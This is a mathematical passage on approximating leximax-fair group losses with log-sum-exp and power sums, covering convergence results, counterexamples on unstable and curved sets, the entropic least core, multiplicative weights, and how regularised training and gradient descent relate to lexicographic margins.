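$$F_c(x) = \frac{1}{c} \ln \sum_{i=1}^n \exp(c\,x_i).$$

This function is a softened version of the largest loss. Suppose an adversary chooses non-negative group weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1 and wants to make the weighted average loss as high as possible. The adversary puts all the weight on the worst-off group, and the average equals the largest loss. If the adversary also pays a penalty for concentrating the weights, the result is log-sum-exp:

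$$F_c(x) = \max_{\lambda} \Big\{ \sum_i \lambda_i x_i - \frac{1}{c} \sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i \Big\}.$$

The quantity $-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$ is the *entropy* of the weights. It is zero when one group has all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when the weights are equal.

Kera and colleagues prove this identity for coalitions, and the same steps work for groups. Let $Z = \sum_i e^{c x_i}$ and $\lambda_i^* = e^{c x_i}/Z$, so that $x_i = \frac{1}{c}(\ln \lambda_i^* + \ln Z)$. Substituting this for $x_i$ turns the expression in braces into

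$$\frac{1}{c} \ln Z - \frac{1}{c} \sum_i \lambda_i \ln \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i^*}.$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of weights. It is never negative and is zero only when the two sets are identical, so the maximum is $\frac{1}{c} \ln Z$, reached at $\lambda = \lambda^*$. Since the entropy lies between 0 and $\ln n$, log-sum-exp exceeds the largest loss by at most $(\ln n)/c$.

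The weights $\lambda^*$ are also the derivatives of $F_c$ with respect to the losses, so they measure how much each group influences training. For M2, with losses (0.30, 0.20, 0.20), the weights are (0.58, 0.21, 0.21) at $c = 10$ and (0.82, 0.09, 0.09) at $c = 22$.

Other penalties also smooth the maximum, but not all of them suit leximax. *Penalty-Based Smoothing and Accelerated Inertial Dynamics for Convex Supremum Optimization* (2026) presents the entropy penalty alongside a quadratic one, which subtracts $\frac{\mu}{2} \sum_i \lambda_i^2$. With the quadratic penalty, once the worst-off group's loss is at least $\mu$ above every other group's, the adversary puts all the weight on that group and the other losses stop affecting the objective. With the entropy penalty, every weight stays above zero, so every group's loss still affects the objective.

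### The two-model example

In the example from the discussion of linear programmes, putting weight $w$ on model $h_1$ and the rest on $h_2$ gives $L_1 = 0.40$, $L_2 = 0.10 + 0.20w$ and $L_3 = 0.20 - 0.10w$, and the leximax optimum is $w = 1/3$. Group 1's term is constant, so the derivative of the exponential loss is zero when

$$0.20\, e^{c L_2} = 0.10\, e^{c L_3}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad L_3 - L_2 = \frac{\ln 2}{c}.$$

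Solving for $w$ gives

$$w = \frac{1}{3} - \frac{\ln 2}{0.3\,c} \approx \frac{1}{3} - \frac{2.31}{c}.$$

This is positive only when $c$ is above about 6.9. Below that, the best weight is zero, which selects $h_2$, the model with the lowest average loss. A very small $c$ always favours a low average, because $e^{c x_i}$ is then close to $1 + c x_i$.

| $c$ | Weight on $h_1$ | Losses |
|---|---|---|
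| Up to 6.9 | 0 | (0.40, 0.100, 0.200) |
| 10 | 0.10 | (0.40, 0.120, 0.190) |
| 100 | 0.31 | (0.40, 0.162, 0.169) |
| 1,000 | 0.331 | (0.40, 0.166, 0.167) |
| Limit | 1/3 | (0.40, 0.167, 0.167) |

Moving weight to $h_1$ raises group 2's loss twice as fast as it lowers group 3's, so at the minimum group 3 must have twice group 2's weight. The linear programme for the second round of freezing gave the same ratio, with multipliers of 1/3 and 2/3. The quadratic penalty would not help here with $\mu$ at 0.10 or below, because group 1 would have all the weight whichever mixture the developer chose, and every mixture would tie.

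### Convergence on stable sets

Abernethy and colleagues connect the exponential loss to the sequential method through a lemma that holds for any set of loss vectors. Let $x$ minimise the exponential loss, and let $z$ be any available vector with $z_{(i)} \le x_{(i)}$ at every rank $i < k$. Then

$$x_{(k)} \le z_{(k)} + \frac{\ln(n - k + 1)}{c}.$$

To prove it, compare the two sums rank by rank. The first $k-1$ terms of $z$'s sum are no larger than those of $x$. Since $x$ has the smallest total, its remaining terms can't add up to more than $z$'s remaining terms. There are $n - k + 1$ of those, and none exceeds $e^{c z_{(k)}}$, so

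$$e^{c x_{(k)}} \le (n - k + 1)\, e^{c z_{(k)}}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $c$ gives the lemma.

The lemma gives exactly the condition for $x$ to be a possible output of the sequential method with tolerance $(\ln n)/c$, which shrinks to zero as $c$ grows. On a lexicographically stable set, a small enough tolerance keeps every rank close to its optimal value, so the exponential minimiser approaches the leximax optimum. The theorem requires stability and the existence of both a leximax optimum and a minimiser of the exponential loss, but not convexity. It guarantees only that no rank is worse than at the optimum by more than a vanishing amount. On a compact convex set, the optimum is unique, so this guarantee is enough for the loss vector itself to converge.

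Every polytope is stable, so the theorem covers random mixtures of any finite list of models.

### Where the minimiser goes to the wrong place

Without stability, even an exact minimiser can stay far from the optimum. Abernethy and colleagues give a counterexample with at least eight groups and a set made of two line segments that share an endpoint. Written as losses for eight groups, the first segment runs from seven losses of 1 and one of 0 to seven losses of 1 and one of 0.5. The second runs from that shared endpoint to one loss of 1.5, six of 0.75 and one of 0.5. The leximax optimum is the start of the first segment, where the exponential loss is $7e^c + 1$.

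Now move a fraction $2/c$ of the way along the second segment. The largest loss rises to $1 + 1/c$, six losses fall to $1 - 1/(2c)$, and the exponential loss is

$$e^c \big( e^{1} + 6 e^{-1/2} \big) + e^{c/2} \approx 6.36\, e^c + e^{c/2}.$$

This is below $7e^c$ for every $c \ge 2$. The minimiser is therefore always on the second segment, and the smallest loss stays at 0.5 instead of falling to 0. As $c$ grows, the rise in the largest loss shrinks only in proportion to $1/c$, so its effect on the exponential never outweighs the gains of six other groups.

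Instability does not always cause this failure. In the three-group version of the two segments, the sequential method goes wrong at every small tolerance, but the exponential minimiser is exactly the leximax optimum for every positive $c$. This is because only one group gains from moving along the second segment, and its loss falls half as fast as the largest loss rises.

These segments don't form a convex set, which leaves the question of whether compactness and convexity would be enough. They are not, as a calculation on the curved set from the discussion of tolerances shows. Losses there satisfy $(L_1 - 1)\,L_3 \ge (1 - L_2)^2$, with $L_2$ and $L_3$ between 0 and 1, and the leximax optimum is (1, 1, 0). Lowering group 2's loss to $1 - b$ requires $L_1$ to be at least $1 + b^2/L_3$, so the exponential loss is at least

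$$e^c \Big( e^{c b^2 / L_3} + e^{-cb} + e^{-c(1 - L_3)} \Big).$$

At the leximax optimum, the expression in brackets is slightly above 2. At $c = 100$, setting $b = 0.0275$ and $L_3 = 0.93$ lowers it to about 1.15. Raising $L_3$ lets group 2's loss fall with less harm to group 1, and adds almost nothing to the sum until $L_3$ is close to 1. Minimising the sum therefore pushes group 3's loss towards its worst possible value.

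| $c$ | Minimiser of the exponential loss |
|---|---|
| 10 | (1.016, 0.899, 0.644) |
| 100 | (1.001, 0.973, 0.930) |
| 1,000 | (1.00002, 0.995, 0.989) |
| Limit | (1, 1, 1) |
| Leximax optimum | (1, 1, 0) |

Convex training losses don't prevent this. Suppose a model has parameters $b$, between 0 and 0.25, and $s$, between 0.25 and 1, and the three groups' losses are $1 + b^2/s$, $1 - b$ and $s$. All three are convex in the parameters, and the leximax optimum is (1, 1, 0.25). The minimisers of the exponential loss are the same as in the table, so group 3's loss again tends to 1 as $c$ increases. A developer who watched the losses settle down would see no sign that anything was wrong.

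### How quickly each rank converges

On every set, including the curved one, the two largest losses converge to their leximax values as $c$ grows. If $x$ minimises the exponential loss, its largest loss is at most $(\ln n)/c$ above the leximax value and its second-largest at most $(\ln(n-1))/c$ above. This follows from the lemma and the earlier observation that slightly loosening the bound on the largest loss cannot raise the smallest achievable second-largest loss. With 20 groups and $c = 100$, neither loss is more than 0.03 above its leximax value. Abernethy and colleagues believe they are the first to prove unconditional convergence for the second rank.

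From the third rank on, no such bound holds for all sets, even stable ones. Their example for utilities is the segment from $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon, 1)$ to $(0, 2/3, 2/3)$, for a small positive $\varepsilon$. Subtracting from 1 turns the ends into losses of $(1 - \varepsilon,\ 1 - \varepsilon,\ 0)$, which is the leximax optimum, and $(1,\ 1/3,\ 1/3)$. Moving away from the optimum raises the largest loss by only $\varepsilon$ but lowers another by about 2/3. The exponential loss is smallest at the wrong end until $c$ exceeds

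$$a = \frac{3}{2} \ln \frac{1/3 - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

After that, the minimiser moves towards the optimum, but the third-largest loss is still at least $a/(3c)$ too high. Convergence can be arbitrarily slow in the sense that a small enough $\varepsilon$ makes $a$ as large as we like.

| $\varepsilon$ | $c$ at which the minimiser leaves the wrong end | Third-largest loss at $c = 10$ | At $c = 100$ | At $c = 1{,}000$ |
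|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.7 | 0.31 | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 19.1 | 0.33 | 0.067 | 0.007 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 39.8 | 0.33 | 0.136 | 0.014 |

The correct value is 0 in every row. The table makes the theorem look less alarming, because $a$ grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. For the minimiser to stay at the wrong end until $c = 100$, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about $4 \times 10^{-30}$. On a segment like this, the exponential loss can also tolerate much larger errors than the sequential method, whose tolerance has to be small compared with $\varepsilon$ itself.

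### How accurate the minimisation must be

The convergence theorem also covers near-minimisers, but only if their error in $E_c$ is less than a fixed fraction $\gamma < 1$ of the smallest term that any group could contribute. The lemma then holds with $\ln \frac{n-k+1}{1-\gamma}$ in place of $\ln(n-k+1)$. If the error were larger than a group's whole term, nearly minimising the sum would not control that group's loss.

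For non-negative losses, every term is at least $e^0 = 1$, so an error below $\gamma$ is enough. But with a largest loss of 0.40 and $c = 100$, the sum is about $2.4 \times 10^{17}$, so the relative error has to be below about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, which is finer than ordinary computer arithmetic can represent.

That condition is sufficient, and less accuracy often works, but the two-model example shows how a solver can fail. At $c = 100$, groups 2 and 3 together contribute about one part in seven billion of the sum. A solver that stopped at a relative error of one part in 100 million could return any weight on $h_1$ between 0 and 0.58, so it might return $h_2$ unchanged. Increasing $c$ brings the exact minimiser closer to the optimum but makes the lower ranks harder for the solver to detect. Subtracting the largest exponent before computing the exponentials, as Kera and colleagues do, avoids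 numbers too large to store but doesn't increase the lower ranks' share of the sum.

### Power sums, alpha-fairness and exponential penalties

Approximation theorists studied a version of this problem long before anyone applied it to fairness. They wanted to fit a function to data so that the largest absolute error was as small as possible, which they call *Chebyshev approximation*. In 1913 George Pólya proposed minimising the sum of the $p$th powers of the errors, which is least squares when $p = 2$, and letting $p$ grow. This is now called the *Pólya algorithm*.

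Several functions may tie for the smallest maximum error. In 1962 John Rice defined the *strict* Chebyshev approximation, which breaks ties by comparing the next-largest errors and so applies leximax to absolute errors. Jean Descloux proved in 1963 that the Pólya algorithm converges to the strict approximation if there are finitely many data points and the candidate functions form a linear family.

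For example, suppose one constant must fit the values 0 and 1, and a second constant must fit 0, 0 and 0.6. The first constant can't do better than an error of 0.5, so any second constant from 0.1 to 0.5 is a Chebyshev solution. The strict solution is 0.30. Minimising the power sum gives a second constant of

$$\frac{0.6}{1 + 2^{1/(p-1)}},$$

which is 0.20 at $p = 2$ and 0.288 at $p = 10$, and tends to 0.30.

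The proof of the lemma also works for power sums of non-negative losses, with $x_{(k)} \le (n-k+1)^{1/p} z_{(k)}$ replacing the additive bound. If the losses are bounded, the slack again shrinks to zero as $p$ grows, so minimisers of the power sum also converge to the leximax optimum on every stable set. On the curved set they fail in the same way as minimisers of the exponential loss, because $L^p$ is close to $e^{p(L-1)}$ when $L$ is near 1.

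Network engineers reached the same idea through *alpha-fairness*, which Jeonghoon Mo and Jean Walrand introduced in work on congestion control in 1998. It chooses positive data rates $x_i$ to maximise

$$\sum_i \frac{x_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},$$

with $\sum_i \ln x_i$ taking its place at $\alpha = 1$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ maximises total traffic. When $\alpha$ is above 1, maximising this sum is the same as minimising $\sum_i (1/x_i)^{\alpha-1}$, which is a power sum with the reciprocal of each rate as its loss. Suppose one connection crosses two links of capacity 1, and each link also carries a connection of its own. The long connection's rate is $1/(1 + 2^{1/\alpha})$, so it gets 0.33 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.41 at $\alpha = 2$ and 0.48 at $\alpha = 10$. The limit is the leximin rate of 0.50. According to Abernethy and colleagues, Mo and Walrand's convergence result assumes that the available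 rates form a convex polytope.

A third line of work comes from *exponential penalties*, which replace the constraints of an optimisation problem with terms that grow steeply when a constraint is violated. To minimise the largest loss, one can minimise a bound $t$ subject to $L_i - t \le 0$ for every group. The penalised version minimises

$$t + \frac{1}{c} \sum_i e^{c(L_i - t)}.$$

For fixed losses, the best $t$ makes the exponentials add up to 1, so $t = F_c(L)$ and the objective equals $F_c(L) + 1/c$. Minimising this penalised objective is therefore the same as minimising the exponential loss.

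For linear programmes, *Asymptotic analysis of the exponential penalty trajectory in linear programming* (San Martín and Cominetti, 1995) shows that, as $c$ grows, the minimiser equals a particular optimal solution plus a fixed vector divided by $c$, plus an error that shrinks exponentially. The formula $1/3 - 2.31/c$ has exactly this form. The expansion also helps to explain why convergence can be proportional to $1/c$ and still be slow in the example above, where the numerator is finite for each segment but grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

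Alvarez (2000), in *Absolute Minimizer in Convex Programming by Exponential Penalty*, proves that for a wider class of convex programmes the penalised solutions converge to what he calls the *absolute minimiser*, the only solution of a series of minimax problems solved one after another. For the linear case, Kera and colleagues require the objective and the constraint functions to be affine (linear plus a constant) in unrestricted parameters, and the set of solutions to be non-empty and compact. The limit is then the solution whose constraint values are best in the leximax ordering. Any restriction on the parameters has to enter as another penalised constraint, so its value is compared along with the groups' losses.

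For nonlinear programmes, Alvarez relies on further general assumptions. Convexity and a compact set of solutions are not enough on their own, because the losses $1 + b^2/s$, $1 - b$ and $s$ give a counterexample once $b^2/s$ is extended to a function that is convex for all $b$ and $s$.

| Result | Conditions for convergence | Does it apply to compact convex sets that are not stable? |
|---|---|---|
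| Descloux, power sums | Absolute errors at finitely many points, linear family of functions | No |
| Mo and Walrand, alpha-fairness | Convex polytope of rates | No |
| Alvarez, linear case | Affine functions, non-empty compact set of solutions | No |
| Alvarez, nonlinear case | Convex programme, further hypotheses | Not to all of them |
| Abernethy and colleagues, all ranks | Stable set | No |
| Abernethy and colleagues, two largest losses | Any set with a leximax optimum and a minimiser | Yes, for those two ranks |

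None of these theorems guarantees convergence at every rank on all compact convex sets, and the curved example rules out any theorem that would.

### The entropic least core

A smooth objective suits the nucleolus because the exact method is slow. In October 2026, Kera and colleagues introduced the *entropic least core*, which divides the joint earnings to minimise the log-sum-exp of the coalitions' excesses, with temperature $\eta = 1/c$. Every positive temperature gives exactly one division, and its largest excess is at most $\eta \ln M$ above the minimum possible, where $M = 2^n - 2$ is the number of coalitions. As $\eta$ falls to zero, the division converges to the pre-nucleolus. The proof uses the linear case of Alvarez's theorem, which applies because each excess is affine in the payoffs and the least core is compact.

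The table below gives the results for the earlier game with four useful players and two distractors. The *Shapley value* gives each player their average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. The minimum-norm column shows the least-core division with the smallest sum of squared payoffs.

| Player (own contribution) | Shapley value | Linear programming solver | Minimum norm | Pre-nucleolus | Entropic least core |
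|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful 1 (6) | 7 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Useful 2 (8) | 9 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Useful 3 (12) | 13 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Useful 4 (14) | 15 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Distractor 1 (5) | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Distractor 2 (5) | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Largest excess | 56 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The last four columns all minimise the largest excess, but only the pre-nucleolus and its smooth approximation also put the useful players in the right order with sensible gaps between them. The minimum-norm division does not distinguish between the useful players.

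To compute the division, Kera and colleagues lower the temperature from 1 to 0.002 in nine stages, starting each stage from the previous stage's answer. The table compares the method's average running times with those of an exact solver. Distances are medians, and "random" refers to games with randomly generated values.

| Game | Players | Entropic least core | Exact solver | Distance to pre-nucleolus | Distance to minimum norm |
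|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8 | 0.4 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 0.003 | 0.081 |
| Medical | 9 | 0.1 seconds | 1.0 second | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Chemical | 13 | 1.1 seconds | 45 seconds | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| House | 16 | 5.4 seconds | 36 minutes | 0.009 | 0.013 |

For the House game, the exact solver's average leaves out the 15 of 30 runs that hit a one-hour limit, so the true gap in running time is larger than the table shows. However, the exact solver uses the slow version of freezing, which tests each unfrozen coalition separately in every round. A version that used multipliers might narrow the gap. The entropic answer for the House game is also only slightly closer to the pre-nucleolus than to the minimum-norm division, so an error of 0.009 is not negligible compared with the difference between the two rules.

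The method still lists every coalition. Sampling them would take less computation but be less reliable. In tests with 10 and 14 players, average precision in identifying distractors fell from 1.00 with all coalitions to 0.97 with half of them and 0.86 with a tenth.

### Multiplicative weights

The minimax algorithm described earlier uses *multiplicative weights*, which means that after each round, every group's weight is proportional to $\exp(\eta \times \text{total loss so far})$. With a constant step size $\eta$, the average of the learner's choices approaches a minimax solution, but not necessarily the leximax one. Umar Syed proved this in 2010 with a family of games with three rows and four columns.

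A smaller example shows what goes wrong. Suppose there are three models:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 |

The first two losses always add up to 1, so the largest loss can't be below 0.50. The leximax optimum puts a weight of 0.77 on C and 0.23 on B, for losses of (0.50, 0.50, 0.07). With $\eta = 1$ and equal starting weights, the learner picks C in the first round, then alternates between B and A forever. The average losses approach (0.50, 0.50, 0.30). This limit is minimax-optimal, but group 3's loss is more than four times its loss at the leximax optimum.

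After the first round, group 1's total loss alternates between 0.3 above group 2's and 0.7 below it. The ratio of their weights therefore alternates between 1.35 and 0.50, which is enough to determine the learner's choice every round. Group 3's total falls behind the other two by about 0.2 per round, so its weight shrinks exponentially and soon has no effect.

Abernethy and colleagues fix this by using a step size of $c/t$ after round $t$. The exponent is then $c$ times each group's *average* loss so far, and the group weights are the weights $\lambda^*$ of log-sum-exp at the current mixture. Picking the best model for those weights and adding it to the average is a step of the *Frank–Wolfe algorithm*, a standard way to minimise a smooth convex function over a polytope. In the example, the average losses for groups 1 and 2 move closer together, so their weights become nearly equal. Group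 3 keeps a small but steady weight, which is enough for the learner to return to C. At $c = 10$ the mixture's losses approach (0.500, 0.500, 0.069), which match the leximax optimum to three decimal places.

After $T$ rounds, the error in log-sum-exp is at most on the order of $(c \ln T)/T$. For a fixed $c$, the algorithm therefore converges to the minimiser of the exponential loss, which may still be some distance from the leximax optimum. Getting closer requires a larger $c$, and the strict accuracy condition for near-minimisers then applies. Together, the two results give a number of rounds that grows exponentially with $c$. The three-model example needs only a moderate $c$, but neither theorem provides a way to determine in advance how large $c$ has to be.

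## Whether regularised training reaches a leximax optimum

Most training includes some regularisation, which favours small parameters among models that fit the data about equally well. When several models tie on the largest loss, regularisation can break the tie, but whether it selects the leximax-optimal model depends on the objective. A developer might add a penalty to the largest group loss, add one to a sum over single examples, or run gradient descent with no explicit penalty.

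### A vanishing ridge penalty on the largest loss

A *ridge penalty* is a multiple $\mu$ of the sum of the squared parameters, $\|\theta\|^2$. The developer minimises

$$\max_i L_i(\theta) + \mu \|\theta\|^2$$

and lets $\mu$ shrink to zero. If the losses are continuous, the set of permitted parameters is closed and a minimax solution exists, the result approaches a minimax solution with the smallest possible norm.

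To prove this, let $m$ be the smallest achievable largest loss, $\theta^\circ$ a minimax solution of smallest norm, and $\theta_\mu$ the penalised solution. Since $\theta_\mu$ does at least as well as $\theta^\circ$ on the penalised objective,

$$\max_i L_i(\theta_\mu) + \mu \|\theta_\mu\|^2 \le m + \mu \|\theta^\circ\|^2.$$

The largest loss under $\theta_\mu$ is at least $m$, so the norm of $\theta_\mu$ is at most that of $\theta^\circ$. The largest loss is also at most $m + \mu\|\theta^\circ\|^2$, which tends to $m$ as $\mu \to 0$. Any limit of the penalised solutions is therefore a minimax solution of smallest norm. If the losses and the set of parameters are convex, there is only one such solution, and $\theta_\mu$ converges to it.

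This argument does not depend on the second-largest loss. In the earlier example with $h_1 = (0.40, 0.30, 0.10)$ and $h_2 = (0.40, 0.10, 0.20)$, every mixture is minimax-optimal. If the penalty applies to the mixture weights, it is $\mu(w^2 + (1-w)^2)$, where $w$ is the weight on $h_1$. For every positive $\mu$, this is smallest at $w = 1/2$, which gives losses (0.40, 0.20, 0.15). The leximax optimum is $w = 1/3$, with losses (0.40, 0.167, 0.167).

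If the developer listed $h_2$ twice, the penalty would spread the weight equally over three entries, so $h_1$ would get 1/3 and the result would be leximax-optimal. Listing $h_1$ twice would give it a total weight of 2/3, and the losses would be (0.40, 0.233, 0.133). Duplicate entries don't change the available loss vectors, so the result is leximax-optimal only by coincidence when $h_2$ is listed twice.

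The minimum-norm solution may not even be Pareto efficient. In the earlier example of a medical test that nobody in group 1 has taken, the losses were $0.3 + a^2$ and $0.1 + a^2 + b^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the errors in two weights. Suppose the correct weight for the test is 0.4. Ignoring the test doesn't affect the largest loss, so the vanishing penalty sets the test's weight to zero. Group 2's loss is then 0.26, although the correct weight would lower it to 0.10 without raising group 1's loss. Kera and colleagues report that minimum norm is nonetheless the usual way to choose among the divisions in the least core.

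Replacing the largest loss with log-sum-exp helps only if the penalty vanishes fast enough. In the two-model example with $c = 100$, a penalty of $\mu = 10^{-6}$ still gives a weight of 0.4999 on $h_1$. The weight comes within 0.01 of 1/3 only when $\mu$ falls to about $10^{-11}$. On a polytope, letting $\mu$ go to zero before raising $c$ leads to the leximax optimum, but raising $c$ first leads to the minimum-norm minimax solution.

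### Margins on separable data

The penalty has a different effect when the loss has no finite minimiser, which happens with the exponential or logistic loss if the model can classify every training example correctly. Let $f_n(\theta)$ be the *margin* of example $n$, which is the model's output multiplied by the correct label, 1 or −1. With the exponential loss, training minimises $\sum_n \exp(-f_n(\theta))$ plus a small penalty on the norm of the parameters $\theta$.

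A model is *homogeneous* of degree $\alpha$ if multiplying all its parameters by $\rho$ multiplies its outputs by $\rho^\alpha$. A linear model has degree 1. A network with $d$ layers, no bias terms and ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, has degree $d$. If we write the parameters as $\rho\theta$, where $\theta$ has norm 1, the training loss becomes

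$$\sum_n \exp(-\rho^\alpha f_n(\theta)).$$

This is the exponential loss with $c = \rho^\alpha$ and a loss vector of negated margins. The penalty is constant among parameters of equal norm, so each penalised solution also has the lowest loss of any parameters with its norm. As the penalty weight goes to zero, the norm grows without limit, and so does $c$.

Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004) study this limit for boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted sum of simple ones, in *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier*. They show that boosting approximately minimises its loss subject to a bound on the sum of the absolute weights, the $\ell_1$ norm. If the data are separable, relaxing the bound leads to a classifier whose smallest margin is as large as possible for its norm.

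Several classifiers may tie for the largest smallest margin. Suppose a linear model has weights $a$ and $b$, and three examples have margins $a + b$, $2a + b$ and $a + 3b$. If $|a| + |b|$ is at most 1, every choice with $a + b = 1$ and neither weight negative achieves the best possible smallest margin, which is 1. The exponential loss at scale $\rho$ selects

$$a = \frac{2}{3} - \frac{\ln 2}{3\rho}$$

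once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.35, and $a = 0$ below that. As $\rho$ grows, the margins approach (1, 1.67, 1.67). This is the *lexicographic max-margin* solution, which maximises the smallest margin, then the second-smallest, and so on. Convergence at every rank follows from the theorem about stable sets, because the margin vectors of a linear model under an $\ell_1$ limit form a polytope.

A ridge penalty leads to a different classifier on the same data. For a given $a^2 + b^2$, $a + b is largest only when $a = b$, so there is no tie to break. When this classifier is scaled so that $a + b = 1$, its margins are (1, 1.5, 2). Both classifiers are lexicographically best, each under its own norm, so calling a classifier lexicographically best means little unless the norm is stated.

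The loss also has to fall quickly enough as the margin grows. *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, by Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, proves a sufficient condition for penalised solutions to approach the maximum margin. A loss of $1/f_n$ falls too slowly. Scaling the parameters of a linear model by $\rho$ divides the whole sum by $\rho$, so the same direction is best at every scale. In the example with the $\ell_1$ limit, $a$ would stay at 0.46 however large the limit became.

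### The theorem for homogeneous networks

*Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models* (Nacson, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2019) claims to extend this result to all continuous homogeneous models, which include many deep networks. Its theorem states that as the limit on the norm grows, the best-fitting parameters, scaled to norm 1, can approach only lexicographic max-margin solutions. This can't hold for all continuous homogeneous models, because the two line segments on which the exponential loss fails are a counterexample.

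We can define a model with two parameters so that, as the direction of its parameter vector goes round a circle, its margins on eight training examples move along the two segments and back. Each margin is 2 minus the corresponding loss. Multiplying the margins by the vector's norm to the power $\alpha$ makes the model continuous and homogeneous. At norm $\rho$, its best fit is the minimiser of the exponential loss on the segments at $c = \rho^\alpha$, which always lies on the wrong segment. The largest margin therefore stays at 1.5, whereas the lexicographic max-margin solution has 2.

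The proof fails where it compares the best fit at norm $\rho$ with its limit. It assumes that if the best fit's margin at some rank falls short of the limit's by $\varepsilon$, then $\exp(\rho^\alpha \varepsilon)$ eventually exceeds the number of examples. But $\varepsilon$ can shrink as fast as $\rho^\alpha$ grows. In the counterexample, the exponential stays at about 2.1, well below 8. Requiring smoothness wouldn't repair the theorem. The same construction with the losses $1 + b^2/s$, $1 - b$ and $s$ from the previous section gives a model that is smooth except possibly at zero, and its margins approach (1, 1, 1) although (1, 1, 1.75) is available.

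A weaker result for homogeneous models follows from the work of Abernethy and colleagues. With $N$ examples, the two smallest margins of the best fit, divided by $\rho^\alpha$, are at most $(\ln N)/\rho^\alpha$ below their lexicographic values. The margins at every rank converge if the margin vectors form a stable set. Linear models satisfy this condition under an $\ell_1$ limit. They also satisfy it under a ridge penalty on separable data, because only one direction then maximises the smallest margin. A deep network satisfies it if all its max-margin solutions have the same margins, but neither paper gives a way to check this for a particular network.

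### Ranking examples is different from ranking groups

Even where the theorem holds, it concerns a ranking of individual training examples, which can differ from a ranking of groups, for example when group A has two examples and group B has one.

| Classifier | Margins in group A | Margin in group B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| Q | 1 and 5 | 2.5 |

Sorted from the smallest, the margins are (1, 2, 3) under P and (1, 2.5, 5) under Q, so Q is better when we compare individual examples. If we represent each group by its smallest margin, P gives (1, 3) and Q gives (1, 2.5), so P is better. The smallest margin is a natural measure for a group because, at a large scale, the hardest example dominates the group's average exponential loss.

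P and Q both classify every training example correctly, so group error rates on the training set don't help to choose between them. Error rates on new cases may still differ greatly, and the ranking of training margins doesn't control them. It also gives absolute priority to the hardest example, even if that example is hard only because somebody mislabelled it. A developer therefore can't cite lexicographic margins as evidence that a network treats groups by the leximax rule.

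### Gradient descent without a penalty

For linear models on separable data, gradient descent and the ridge path converge in the same direction. Nacson and colleagues cite results that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the classifier that maximises the smallest margin relative to its Euclidean norm. Steepest descent under another norm maximises the margin relative to that norm. In the three-example problem, gradient descent therefore approaches $a = b$, as the ridge solution does, rather than the $\ell_1$ solution with $a = 2/3$.

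Training reaches a leximax optimum slowly. If a margin $m$ grows at a rate proportional to $e^{-m}$, as in the simplest case of one example, it increases with the logarithm of training time. Raising it from 10 to 20 takes about 22,000 times as long as reaching 10. Early stopping therefore acts like a small $c$, which gives the average more influence and the worst case less.

For non-linear homogeneous models, Nacson and colleagues prove only that gradient descent approaches a *stationary point* of the margin problem, where no small change in direction improves the smallest margin to first order. They assume that the margins are twice differentiable in the parameters, which excludes ReLU units, and that the training loss goes to zero. They also assume that the ratios among the parameters and among the losses converge, and that the gradients of the smallest-margin examples are linearly independent.

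A stationary point can have a much smaller margin than the best one. Suppose the output is $u_1^4 x_1 + u_2^4 x_2$, and the only training example has inputs (1, 2) and label 1. For parameters of norm 1, the best possible margin is 2, which requires using only $u_2$. If gradient descent starts at $u_1 = 1.5$ and $u_2 = 1$ and takes very small steps, $u_1$ grows without limit while $u_2$ never exceeds 3. The direction of the parameters therefore tends to (1, 0), which has a margin of 1. Minimising the loss plus a ridge penalty exactly, and letting the penalty shrink to zero, would have given the margin of 2.

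Weakening the assumptions about the network would not help extend this theorem to leximax, because its condition for a stationary point involves only the examples with the smallest margin and does not constrain the second-smallest. A proof that gradient descent reaches a lexicographic solution would have to show that gradient descent maximises the smallest margin and then breaks ties correctly, and Nacson and colleagues prove neither for deep networks.

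Networks whose parts have different depths are not homogeneous. In these networks, Nacson and colleagues find a priority among parts of the model, unrelated to which examples or groups are worst off. Multiplying a part's output by 10,000 requires parameters 10,000 times larger if the part has degree 1, but only 10 times larger if it has degree 4. When the limit on the norm is large, the best fit to separable data therefore uses the shallowest part as little as possible, and not at all if the other parts can classify the data alone.

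If the loss has a finite minimum, early stopping and ridge penalties can be closely related. Nacson and colleagues cite a proof that, for smooth and strongly convex losses, the iterates of gradient descent stay close to the solutions of a corresponding penalised problem. But a strongly convex loss has only one minimiser, so neither method has to choose among several.

### Group weights and group DRO

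Developers often try to protect small or badly served groups by giving more weight to examples from those groups. On separable data, the weights have less effect the longer training continues. Multiplying an example's term by a weight $v$ adds $(\ln v)/\rho^\alpha$ to its loss, which goes to zero as $\rho$ grows. If the margin vectors form a polytope, or only one of them maximises the smallest margin, fixed positive weights don't change the limit. Nacson and colleagues mention experiments by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting the data didn't affect the final solution, and leave the explanation to future work.

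In the three-example problem with the $\ell_1$ limit, giving the second example ten times the weight of the others changes $a$ from 0.62 to 0.77 at $\rho = 5$, but only from 0.664 to 0.672 at $\rho = 100$. With early stopping or a stronger penalty, the result again depends on the weights the developer chose, and it may be far from the leximax optimum.

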